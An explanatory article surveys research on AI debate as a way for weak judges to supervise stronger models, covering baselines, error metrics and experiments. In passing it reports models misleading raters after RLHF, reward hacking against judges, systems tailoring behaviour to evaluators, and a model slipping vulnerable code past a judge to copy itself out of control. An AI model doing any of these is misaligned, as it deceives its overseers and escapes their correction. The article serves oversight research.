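# What a convincing test of AI debate would require: weak judges, strong debaters, hard questions and checked sources

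## Debate and the problem of supervising a stronger system

Debate, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), is a method by which people could supervise AI systems that know more or reason better than they do. Two capable systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which debater is right. The judge doesn't need to be able to find the answer alone, only to tell who has the better case after each debater has attacked the other's. Debate is difficult to test because it is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up.

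### Where approval stops tracking quality

Developers shape language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated kinds of output more frequent. This works well when the raters can tell good behaviour from bad, as Burns, Izmailov and colleagues observed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

When a model is trained on human ratings, a correct answer and a subtly wrong one get the same reward if the rater cannot tell them apart, and the wrong one gets more if it reads more smoothly. Burns and colleagues gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of intricate code. A human rater could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. A model can give wrong answers that raters reward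 without intending to deceive them. Irving and Askell pointed out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that a system that learns from human ratings might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) observed the effect in question answering and programming. After RLHF, human evaluators approved more of the model's outputs, but the outputs were not necessarily more correct, and the evaluators accepted a substantially larger share of the wrong ones. Models trained on a reward tied to correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem.

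Replacing the human rater with an AI model does not remove the difficulty. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the grader may have hidden biases, or that a more powerful model may learn to exploit it. Christiano was still raising this concern in November 2026, when he said at lectures in Toronto that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). According to a summary by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

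### The debate game

Irving and colleagues began by sorting tasks by difficulty. If a person can do a task, a model can learn it by copying them. If a person cannot do the task but can recognise when it is done well, such as making a robot do a backflip, the model can learn from the person's ratings. On harder tasks, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be mistaken, and so may the objection to that criticism. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until the person has enough information to decide.

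Both debaters see the question and each states an answer. A debater who thinks the opponent's answer is correct may give the same one, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss. This matters because the judge has no independent measure of honesty, so if the rules rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies.

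The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The intuition is that a liar has to keep the story consistent with every fact the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. The rules also make refutation easier, since a debater wins by refuting a single point and need not answer the rest. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

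Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical matter that could turn out differently in different settings. It could fail if one debater were so much stronger that the other could not refute its lies, or if the judge would not give up a false belief whatever the debaters said. Irving and Askell later suggested that debate might correct the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen the errors of judges below it. They offered the threshold as an intuition and did not know which side of it people fall on.

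The theoretical case for debate is an analogy with computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory a problem demands. In this analogy, the judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. H alone can decide the questions *q* in the class called P. With one message *x* from a powerful system, it can settle questions in the larger class NP, where the answer is yes if ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) = 1, that is, if some message exists that H accepts. If an opponent can reply with *y*, the answer is yes if ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, that is, if some message exists that H accepts whatever the reply. Each further move adds another quantifier. If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer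 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

A counting problem shows how a weak judge can decide a hard question. Suppose debater A states how many prime numbers lie below 2³⁰, roughly a billion, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and debater B says which. A then splits that half, B again picks the false part, and after thirty splits a single number remains. The judge only has to add and subtract along the way, then test whether that number is prime.

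The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge with limited computing power who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues therefore presented it as a reason for hope and left the question of how real judges behave to experiments.

### From a large question to a small one

Suppose an AI model has written a 400,000-line billing program for a water company. The manager who must approve it cannot read code and wants to know whether it ever charges a household twice for the same month. Debater A says no. Debater B says yes, claiming that a household that moves mid-month gets a full bill at both addresses. This narrows the dispute from the whole program to how it bills households that move mid-month.

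A replies that the program closes the old account before it opens the new one and divides the month between them. The manager, who had not thought of this, would probably now side with A. B answers that this step runs only when both addresses are in the same billing district. A concedes this but says a nightly clean-up deletes duplicate bills after moves between districts. B replies that the clean-up matches bills by account number, and a household that changes district gets a new number. B asks the manager to enter a test customer who moves from district 3 to district 5 on 14 March. The manager does so, the program produces two bills, each for the whole of March, and A has no further reply.

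The manager settled a question about every route through the program by reading two bills. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language announcement of the proposal, compared debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The manager could also have gone wrong by stopping after the first reply, when A looked right. In the game Irving and colleagues described, the debate ends when one side no longer expects any statement to change the judge's mind, regardless of how certain the judge feels.

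If the program had been correct, the manager would have had less direct evidence. B would have named a customer, the two bills would have divided March correctly, and A would have won. But one customer's correct bills don't prove that all 400,000 lines are correct. The manager could infer that only by reasoning that B had every incentive to find a fault and would have chosen a better example if one existed. Irving and colleagues made the same point about the board game Go, where one game is evidence about the best opening move only when both players are strong. A debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and the rest of the tree affects the verdict only through the debaters' skill in choosing that path.

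### Why the proposal concerns training

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, as well as a way to help judges with hard questions. Two copies of a model would play the game against each other many times, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. This is self-play, the method by which AlphaZero learned Go. If honesty wins, the model should learn to open with answers that would survive a debate, and users could then take the opening answer without holding the debate. People would not have to judge every game in training, because a separate model could learn to predict their verdicts and stand in for them most of the time.

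Irving and Askell warned that if honest debaters win when nobody has practised, the experiment may have missed that practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. The effect of training real debaters on judges' verdicts is therefore a separate question.

### Weak supervisors over strong models

In 2018, language models could not yet sustain a free-form debate, and no system surpassed people at every task. Irving and colleagues suggested giving debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that their extra knowledge would substitute for better reasoning. Many later experiments hide a text from the judge for this reason.

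Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed choosing supervisors who know less than an existing model. Cotra's example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained on a great deal of writing about illness. It could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated them. Cotra asked how people who understood less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know they had succeeded.

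Cotra proposed to "sandwich" the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable, and then to look for a procedure that lets the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a coding model, with software engineers providing the standard of comparison, or people who speak only English might supervise translation into French. In the discussion under the post, Cotra agreed with a reader that the experts and their data must stay entirely out of the training process. Otherwise, success might come from the experts' knowledge rather than from the procedure.

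A sceptic in the same discussion said that business owners who know no law have long had to get good contracts from lawyers who do not know what the owners want, and that nobody has found a good solution in practice. Cotra accepted that sandwiching might be hard without new ideas, but thought that trying it could help produce them.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the suggestion into an experimental design. "Scalable oversight" means supervision that stays reliable as models become more capable than their supervisors, and debate is one candidate. In their design, non-experts work with a model that has most of the skills for a task but does not reliably apply them as asked. They may use any technique except consulting experts or anything experts have written, and they stop when they are confident of the result.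 Experts then score it. Researchers can revise the technique and repeat the cycle, but the aim is a technique that works on the first attempt, because with a truly superhuman model there would be no experts to score the result.

Bowman and colleagues also allowed a cheaper version, in which multiple-choice questions with known answers replace the experts. They thought debate was particularly well suited to such tests. A debater defending a wrong answer is under pressure to make the best case for it, so even a model that is ordinarily helpful will behave like a capable, misaligned one during the debate.

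While debate tries to make the supervisor better, Burns and colleagues left the supervisor as it was and asked whether a strong model could learn more from poor supervision than the supervisor knew. They reasoned that a strong model may already have the relevant knowledge from its initial training on large amounts of text, in which case the supervisor only needs to draw it out.

They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label fresh examples, errors included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling. They then computed the share of the gap that the weak labels had closed:

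performance gap recovered = (strong model on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (ceiling − weak model)

In a hypothetical case where the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the result is 15 ÷ 30, or one half. A value of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the poor labels.

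### Why someone has to know the answer

All of these designs need ground truth, meaning correct answers that the experimenters hold and use for scoring. Irving and Askell explain that this makes debate hard to test. Debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, because developers can train directly on such a source where one exists. But without ground truth, an experimenter cannot tell whether debate has enlightened a judge or fooled them, since the judge is convinced either way. Irving and Askell's solution was to begin with questions that the experimenters can answer and the judge cannot.

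Many questions are unsuitable for testing debate. The false answer has to be plausible, or the honest debater could win just because the other answer is obviously wrong. The complete argument should be too long to fit into the debate, or one debater could simply write out a proof. The judge must also be able to check something. If only the debaters have seen how a coin landed, arguing about it won't help the judge. The ground truth may be approximate. For debates between specialists, Irving and Askell were willing to accept an answer that the field, or just the two debaters, agreed on.

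Every such test therefore uses questions that somebody can already settle, although the method is meant for questions that nobody can. Cotra argued that the gap between the two need not be large. If a procedure works in several domains and for supervisors at several levels of ability, without relying on experts, she saw no particular reason for it to fail when the model moves from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. Burns and colleagues were more cautious about their own version of the analogy. They wrote that a small model's mistakes may differ in kind from the mistakes people will make. They also wrote that human-level skill may be easier to draw out of a model than knowledge no human has written down, because models learn from text in which humans display that skill.

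## Which claim is tested, and against what baseline

A researcher who has questions with known answers must still decide what to score and what to compare it with. "Debate works" may mean that debate makes a judge more accurate, or that it produces more accurate reward labels, the verdicts used to train a model. It may also mean that training on debate makes the model's own answers more accurate or more honest, or that such benefits last as the gap in ability between debaters and judge grows. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next, and a debate result can look good against one baseline and bad against another.

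### Four claims that need different measurements

To show that debate makes a judge more accurate, an experimenter needs the judge's answers to comparable questions with and without a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies. They chose the true one 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards.

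A reward label is harder to get right because it is a verdict on whatever answer a model writes, and every answer may be wrong. In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, Elasky and Nakasako (2026) let two debaters write their own solutions to programming problems and let the judge reject both. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdict was correct 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after two separate one-sided arguments. Elasky and Nakasako think that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. An experiment that always includes a correct option cannot detect this error. A test of reward labels therefore has to count the judge's mistakes on answers a model actually writes, including cases where all of them are wrong.

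Accurate labels do not guarantee a better model, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) acknowledge about their own results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A judge who did well on an untrained model's arguments may do badly once the model has been trained to win. The direct test is to train one copy of a model with debate and another with the same judge but no opponent, then score both on new problems against answers that neither training run used. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, but scored only the final answer. A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so a claim about honesty would need further evidence.

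One protocol can also produce more correct answers than another even though its judge is less accurate. On the hardest questions Elasky and Nakasako tried, debate between a proposer and a critic produced correct answers 18.4 percentage points more often than consultancy did, but the judge's verdicts stayed more accurate under consultancy.

Testing the claim about a growing gap requires repeating the same measurement at several gap sizes. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, compared debaters from different stages of training and plotted the judge's accuracy against each debater's win rate. A rising line is encouraging, but the judge's verdicts also determine the win rate, so it measures skill at persuading that judge. The line also covers only debaters that already exist. An experimenter can widen the gap further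 by choosing a weaker judge, but this is an imperfect substitute for a much stronger debater, which might find errors that nobody has noticed, whereas people already know about the errors a weak judge makes.

### The judge alone

The simplest baseline is the judge's accuracy without debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) measured this for questions about an article, both with and without giving the judge the article. Debate should lead to more accurate answers than the judge gives alone without the article. Comparing debate with the judge who has the article shows how much accuracy is lost when the evidence comes only through debaters.

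Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer just before the debate. This lets the experimenters compare each judge's answer after the debate with what that judge already believed, and count how many switched to the right answer and how many to the wrong one. Asking beforehand may also affect the result, since people who have just committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

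Solo accuracy is also a weak baseline when debaters write their own answers, because the judge in a debate sees a strong model's answer as well as the arguments, and the answer alone may help. When Elasky and Nakasako showed the judge only the proposed solutions, verdicts were at least as accurate as after a debate in nearly every condition. A comparison with solo accuracy alone would have credited the debate for information that the judge could have had without it.

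### Assigned consultancy

In consultancy, one strong model, the consultant, argues to the judge with no opponent. In the assigned version, the experimenter tells the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. In some experiments, the judge can ask the consultant questions. Researchers use this baseline as a simplified, pessimistic picture of RLHF, in which training leaves the model as likely to argue for a false answer as for a true one.

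Consultancy also resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares it to deployment, where one person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. But in experiments, the consultant is told to defend the wrong answer half the time, unlike a deployed model, and this difference can determine the result.

Suppose a judge endorses 80% of what a consultant says, whether or not it is true. If the consultant is right with probability *p*, the judge is correct when endorsing a true answer or rejecting a false one:

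accuracy = 0.8 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

Suppose the judge accepts the consultant's answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. With assigned sides, the consultant argues for the right answer half the time (*p* = 0.5), and the judge's accuracy is 0.40 + 0.10 = 50%. If the consultant chooses its own side and is right 90% of the time, accuracy is 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%. A debate in which the judge scores 70% therefore beats assigned consultancy by 20 points but loses by 4 to consultancy where the consultant chooses. A judge who always believed the consultant who chooses would score 90%.

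The ranking also depends on how hard the questions are. If the same consultant is right only 60% of the time, the judge's accuracy falls to 56%, well below the accuracy with debate. The two methods are equally accurate when the consultant is right five times in six.

The 80% is invented, but real judges also tend to believe the consultant. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before they retrained it as a judge. They did so partly because a judge who believes nearly everyone makes consultancy too easy for debate to beat. Julian Michael raised the same problem in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), about an earlier experiment whose AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

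### Open consultancy

Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that researchers should compare debate with a consultant that chooses its own side. Open consultancy is a way to train a model that might be trying to deceive its supervisor. The model picks an answer and justifies it. A less expert judge estimates how likely the answer is to be correct, and that estimate is the model's reward. After training, users take the model's answer without consulting the judge.

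This can work even with a dishonest model if the truth is easier to defend. Let *c*₁ be the convincingness of the best case for the correct answer and *c*₂ that of the best case for the wrong answer. A reward-seeking model that can tell which case is more convincing will pick the correct answer if *c*₁ > *c*₂ and the wrong one if *c*₁ < *c*₂.

Roger also described a case in which open consultancy beats debate. Suppose that true answers are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to each argument is mostly noise that the model cannot predict. A consultant does best by always defending the truth, so it always chooses the right answer. In a debate, the judge compares two noisy impressions. If the average convincingness is +0.1 for the truth and −0.1 for the falsehood, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1, the judge prefers the truth only about 56% of the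 time. The example assumes that putting the two arguments side by side does not change how convincing either one is. Roger called this assumption somewhat unrealistic, and debate is supposed to work by changing how convincing the arguments are.

A researcher who had helped run earlier debate experiments defended the 50/50 assignment in the comments. If a model is already right 90% of the time, a supervisor can score 90% just by deferring to it, which isn't possible in a debate between assigned sides. Starting both methods at 50% makes it easier to see how much the judge learned from each. The commenter added that debaters would also choose their answers in real training, so open consultancy should be compared with equally open debate. Roger agreed that debate used as a training reward would have the same advantage, and accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline".

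Another commenter objected that how convincing an argument is isn't fixed. A consultant could argue plausibly that √3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either case if they heard only that one, but a judge who heard both would have to choose. Roger replied that debate would probably do better with very capable systems, but that experiments would have to show when and on which tasks this begins to matter.

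Both baselines seem necessary to me because each addresses a different doubt, but published versions of open consultancy are usually weaker than what Roger described. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, for example, kept the assigned consultancies in which the assigned side matched the model's own answer, rather than training a consultant to convince. The score then depends heavily on how often today's models are right. They also reported the judge's accuracy separately for cases where the consultant chose correctly and cases where it did not, which helps to fix this problem. In the invented example those figures are 80% and 20%, and a supervisor should worry about the second.

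### A single critique, and the same computation without an opponent

Debate may beat consultancy only because the judge gets a second opinion. Elasky and colleagues tested this with proposer-critic debate, in which a proposer writes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the two then exchange further speeches. Dropping everything after the critic's opening made no measurable difference. In the pairs of models where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94–99% of cases. An experiment without a baseline that stops at the critic's opening cannot show that the exchange of arguments contributed anything.

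A debate also uses more computation than a single consultant, so a fair baseline should use the same amount without an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues introduced double consultancy for a related purpose. In this setup, one consultant argues for each answer and the judge reads both, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote. This closed most of the gap between debate and assigned consultancy in their reading-comprehension task, which suggests that debate's advantage there came mostly from showing the judge both sides and less from rebuttal. They also tried a version in which the judge scores the two consultants separately and the experimenter averages the scores.

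Elasky and colleagues instead ran two independent consultants who each defended a solution of their own. On programming problems, debate still did better. Both this control and the one used by Arnesen and colleagues double the number of speakers, but only Arnesen and colleagues guaranteed that the judge would hear a case for each side. Another way to use the computation is to ask the strong model repeatedly and take the most common answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues cite an earlier finding that debate among models trying to improve their own reasoning did no better than such a vote with the same number of responses.

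### Counting the judge's errors

When a judge accepts or rejects a model's answer, there are four possible outcomes. TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts and TN the number of wrong answers the judge rejects. FP counts wrong answers accepted, and FN correct answers rejected. The usual measures combine these counts:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- false acceptance = FP ÷ (FP + TN)
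- false rejection = FN ÷ (FN + TP)
- macro-F1 = ½ × [2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) + 2TN ÷ (2TN + FP + FN)]
- Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them correct. One judge accepts all 100. A more careful judge accepts 60 of the correct answers and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

| Measure | Accepts everything | Careful judge |
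|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| False acceptance | 100% | 25% |
| False rejection | 0% | 25% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 by convention | 0.42 |

When most answers are correct, or most are wrong, a judge can score high accuracy by giving the same verdict every time. Elasky and colleagues therefore chose macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and wrong answers. But macro-F1 doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes, and this matters in training. Accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for bad reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. A test should therefore report the two error rates separately. On one set of programming problems, Elasky and Nakasako found that the judge accepted 90% of wrong solutions after debate, 39% after paired consultancies and 30% when it saw only the solutions.

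Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the judge's verdicts are unrelated to which answers are correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used it because it takes into account true and false positives and true and false negatives, and is less misleading than accuracy when most answers are of one kind. They defined reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors, as a fall in this correlation during training.

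The correlation can also fall without any hacking. If a judge accepts 25% of incorrect answers and rejects 25% of correct ones, the correlation is 0.50 when half the model's answers are correct. If the model improves to 95% correct, the correlation drops to 0.24, although the judge is as reliable as before. A falling correlation is much better evidence of hacking when the model's accuracy falls too, as it did in the training run without a critic.

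### Performance gap recovered

The measure that Burns and colleagues devised for weak supervision gives the share of a gap that a method closes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues applied the same formula to debate training with different endpoints. Their floor was a model trained with the same judge and no critic, and their ceiling was a model trained on the correct answers:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) ÷ (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 ÷ 0.0467 ≈ 45%

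The 45% is thus an improvement of about two percentage points. This is a real gain, but readers who see only the 45% may imagine a much larger one. They may also take it for the kind of figure Burns and colleagues reported, but their floor was the weak supervisor's own performance.

The measure becomes unstable when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is small. In one comparison from *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the weak model scored 11.6% on a mathematics test and the ceiling was 12.6%, so each tenth of a point in the result changes the measure by ten percentage points. On an ethics test, the weak model scored higher than the ceiling, which made the formula meaningless. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports plain test accuracy in its main text because differences between weak models in the recovered gap were uninformative.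 Reporting the three underlying scores avoids most of these problems.

### Agent score difference

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argued that judge accuracy is the wrong target if the goal is to make models truthful. They imagined a method, OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would score very well on judge accuracy while providing no oversight.

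Their alternative compares what a model earns by arguing for the truth with what it earns by arguing for a falsehood. Let *p*₁ be the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and *p*₂ the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that:

agent score difference = log *p*₁ − log *p*₂

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. In the earlier example, the judge believes the consultant 80% of the time whether it tells the truth or lies. If we treat that rate as a probability, the difference is 0 however often the consultant chooses correctly. For a debate in which the judge gives the true answer 70% and the false one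 30%, the difference is about 0.85. By this measure, the debate scores higher than both forms of consultancy.

Since logarithms become infinite at zero, Sudhir and colleagues used a squared-error version of the score, which simplifies to 2(*p*₁ − *p*₂) and runs from −2 to 2. They tested 100 school mathematics problems with one judge model, GPT-4o mini, and gave some of the arguing models a calculator. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, a single one-sided argument 1.23, and consultancy with questions from the judge between 0.28 and 0.37. Debate therefore beat consultancy by a large margin but beat the judge alone by less than 0.2. The problems were easy enough for the judge to do well unaided.

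Sudhir and colleagues also asked whether the incentive to tell the truth, measured by the "agent score difference", grows as models become more capable. They measured capability by an "expected agent score", the score a model would get if it argued more often for whichever side scored better. In debate the two measures rose together, which they took as a hopeful sign. But when two copies of a model debate simultaneously, much of this pattern follows from how the scores are calculated. If the judge gives the true answer probability *p*, then with logarithmic scores and their standard setting the expected agent score is *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). When *p* is above one half, both this score and the agent score difference rise with *p*, so they would rise together whatever had made the judge more accurate. Measuring skill in matches against other models, as Arnesen and colleagues did,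 avoids this circularity.

The benchmark also relies on a model that plays honest and dishonest roles on request, and a model that lies for its own reasons might lie better. The benchmark's scores are averages, but Sudhir and colleagues suggested also looking at the worst cases, because one piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses might be enough to let a model copy itself out of its developer's control.

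## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the evidence

Most early experiments on debate created information asymmetry by showing the debaters evidence that was hidden from the judge. The debaters knew more than the judge but may not have reasoned any better. Researchers began there because an experimenter can easily create a gap in knowledge by covering up a picture or a story. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Whether knowing more can stand in for thinking better depends on why debate helps a judge who lacks evidence.

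### The 2018 image game

Irving and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs saw a digit that was hidden from the judge. One program named the digit truthfully, the other falsely, and they took turns uncovering single pixels until the judge had seen four or six. A program could pick a misleading pixel but could not alter one. The judge was a small neural network, trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels, and it chose whichever of the two named digits fitted the uncovered pixels better.

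Given six random pixels, the network recognised 59.4% of the digits. After a six-pixel debate, it chose the honest program's digit on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The debate results are more impressive than they would be for a single choice between two digits, because the experimenters tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted it as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

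The dishonest program did much better when it didn't have to name a digit in advance and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for it. The honest program then won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. When the dishonest program won, the judge had usually mistaken the digit for an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let the programs uncover only bright pixels, so the honest program could not show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

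Irving and colleagues also built a version for people, in which two debaters discuss a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog and each may reveal one pixel. For example, the honest debater might say that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar might say it is a blade of grass. The honest debater can reply that grass would also be green just above or below the spot, which weakens the lie before anyone has revealed a pixel. They played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult, but they reported no formal results.

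The digit experiment did not test a program that chose pixels without an opponent. It therefore showed that debate works better than randomly chosen pixels, but could not show that competition between the debaters helped.

### Two studies that found no gain

Later experiments replaced the picture with a story. QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Its harder questions are the ones that careful readers answer correctly but most hurried readers get wrong.

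In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read passages and argue for one of two answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three excerpts as support. Neither side replied to the other. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to pick an answer. All of them could look at the passage, some also saw the excerpts, and others saw both the excerpts and the arguments.

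The excerpts improved workers' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not. On the questions where the wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, about half of the total, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with excerpts added and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. In a survey, workers who said they had read the excerpts were more accurate, but those who said they had read the arguments were not. Nearly a quarter said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

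The arguments in the earlier experiment did not answer each other, so a rebuttal might have helped. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added one. The experimenters kept the 16 best judges from a pilot, gave them up to five minutes for each judgment and let them abstain. Judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time and wrongly 17.5% when they saw only the passage and excerpts, compared with 72.2% and 20.7% when they also saw arguments and rebuttals. When the experimenters made abstaining more attractive, the share of wrong answers was almost the same with and without arguments. None of the differences was statistically significant.

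One of their questions, about the main concern of an alien ship, shows the limits of a single rebuttal. The correct answer was to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's references to its "masters" and inferred that these were probably bounty hunters. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No excerpt can prove that, so a judge could only wait to see whether the writer defending the wrong answer produced a passage that did mention them, and the exchange ended before that writer had to respond.

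### Skilled debaters and a judge who has not read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not read the story, only what the debaters wrote and the short excerpts they chose to reveal. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could question the debaters. The judge could end the debate or take a small penalty to continue. The 19 participants, who both debated and judged, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers.

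When people argued, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 assigned consultancies. In nine out of ten debates, the judge had started within five percentage points of 50–50, so the debates were clearly informative. The advantage over consultancy is less certain, because its p-value was 0.04 and, with samples of this size, one or two different verdicts would have raised it above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also started collecting consultancies four months after the debates, with a somewhat different group of people. They checked their analysis with partial controls for such differences.

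Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, did the arguing. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at lying, which makes consultancy look safer than it is. Judges of GPT-4 consultancies were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), whereas dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

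Michael and colleagues concluded that, as experts become more skilled, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. Their data fit this conclusion, but they compared students with a language model, which differ in much more than skill. The difference between human and AI debates was also not significant.

### Language models as debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of debaters' skill more directly. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds about a QuALITY story that the judge could not read, and software marked which of their quotations matched the text. To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write up to 32 versions of an argument, and another model selected the one most likely to convince the judge. In the main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions. The 21 human judges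 gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions across debates and consultancies.

| Judge | No help | Assigned consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or more |

The unaided human figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets. Difficulty is probably not the main cause, since human judges scored between 86% and 92% after GPT-4 debates on several other sets. The last human figure comes from readers who helped build QuALITY. The model judge scored 54% under consultancy partly because it accepted almost any consultant's answer.

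Khan and colleagues then ran a tournament among 20 debaters built from four models. When debaters that won more often debated copies of themselves, the judge chose the correct answer more often. Extra persuasiveness helped a debater more when it was defending the truth. In consultancy, the judge's accuracy fell as the consultant became more persuasive. This is the best evidence from hidden-text experiments that competition can make persuasive skill help the judge find the correct answer. However, the models' earlier training had encouraged honesty, and Khan and colleagues did not know whether the result would hold for models inclined to deceive.

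### Why the results differ

The judges in the two studies by Parrish and colleagues could read part of the story. They were right about 70–75% of the time without any arguments, which left less room for improvement, and reading the arguments left them less time for the passage. Judges who had never seen the story started close to chance and had only the arguments to rely on.

The baselines also differed. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments add anything once the judge has good excerpts. Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed experts are better than one unreliable expert, and never showed a judge the excerpts alone. Khan and colleagues did test excerpts alone, with a model as judge. The judge was more accurate when the debaters could only quote than when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. The negative and positive studies therefore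 agree, on the question both groups tested, that excerpts helped the judge but adding arguments to them did not.

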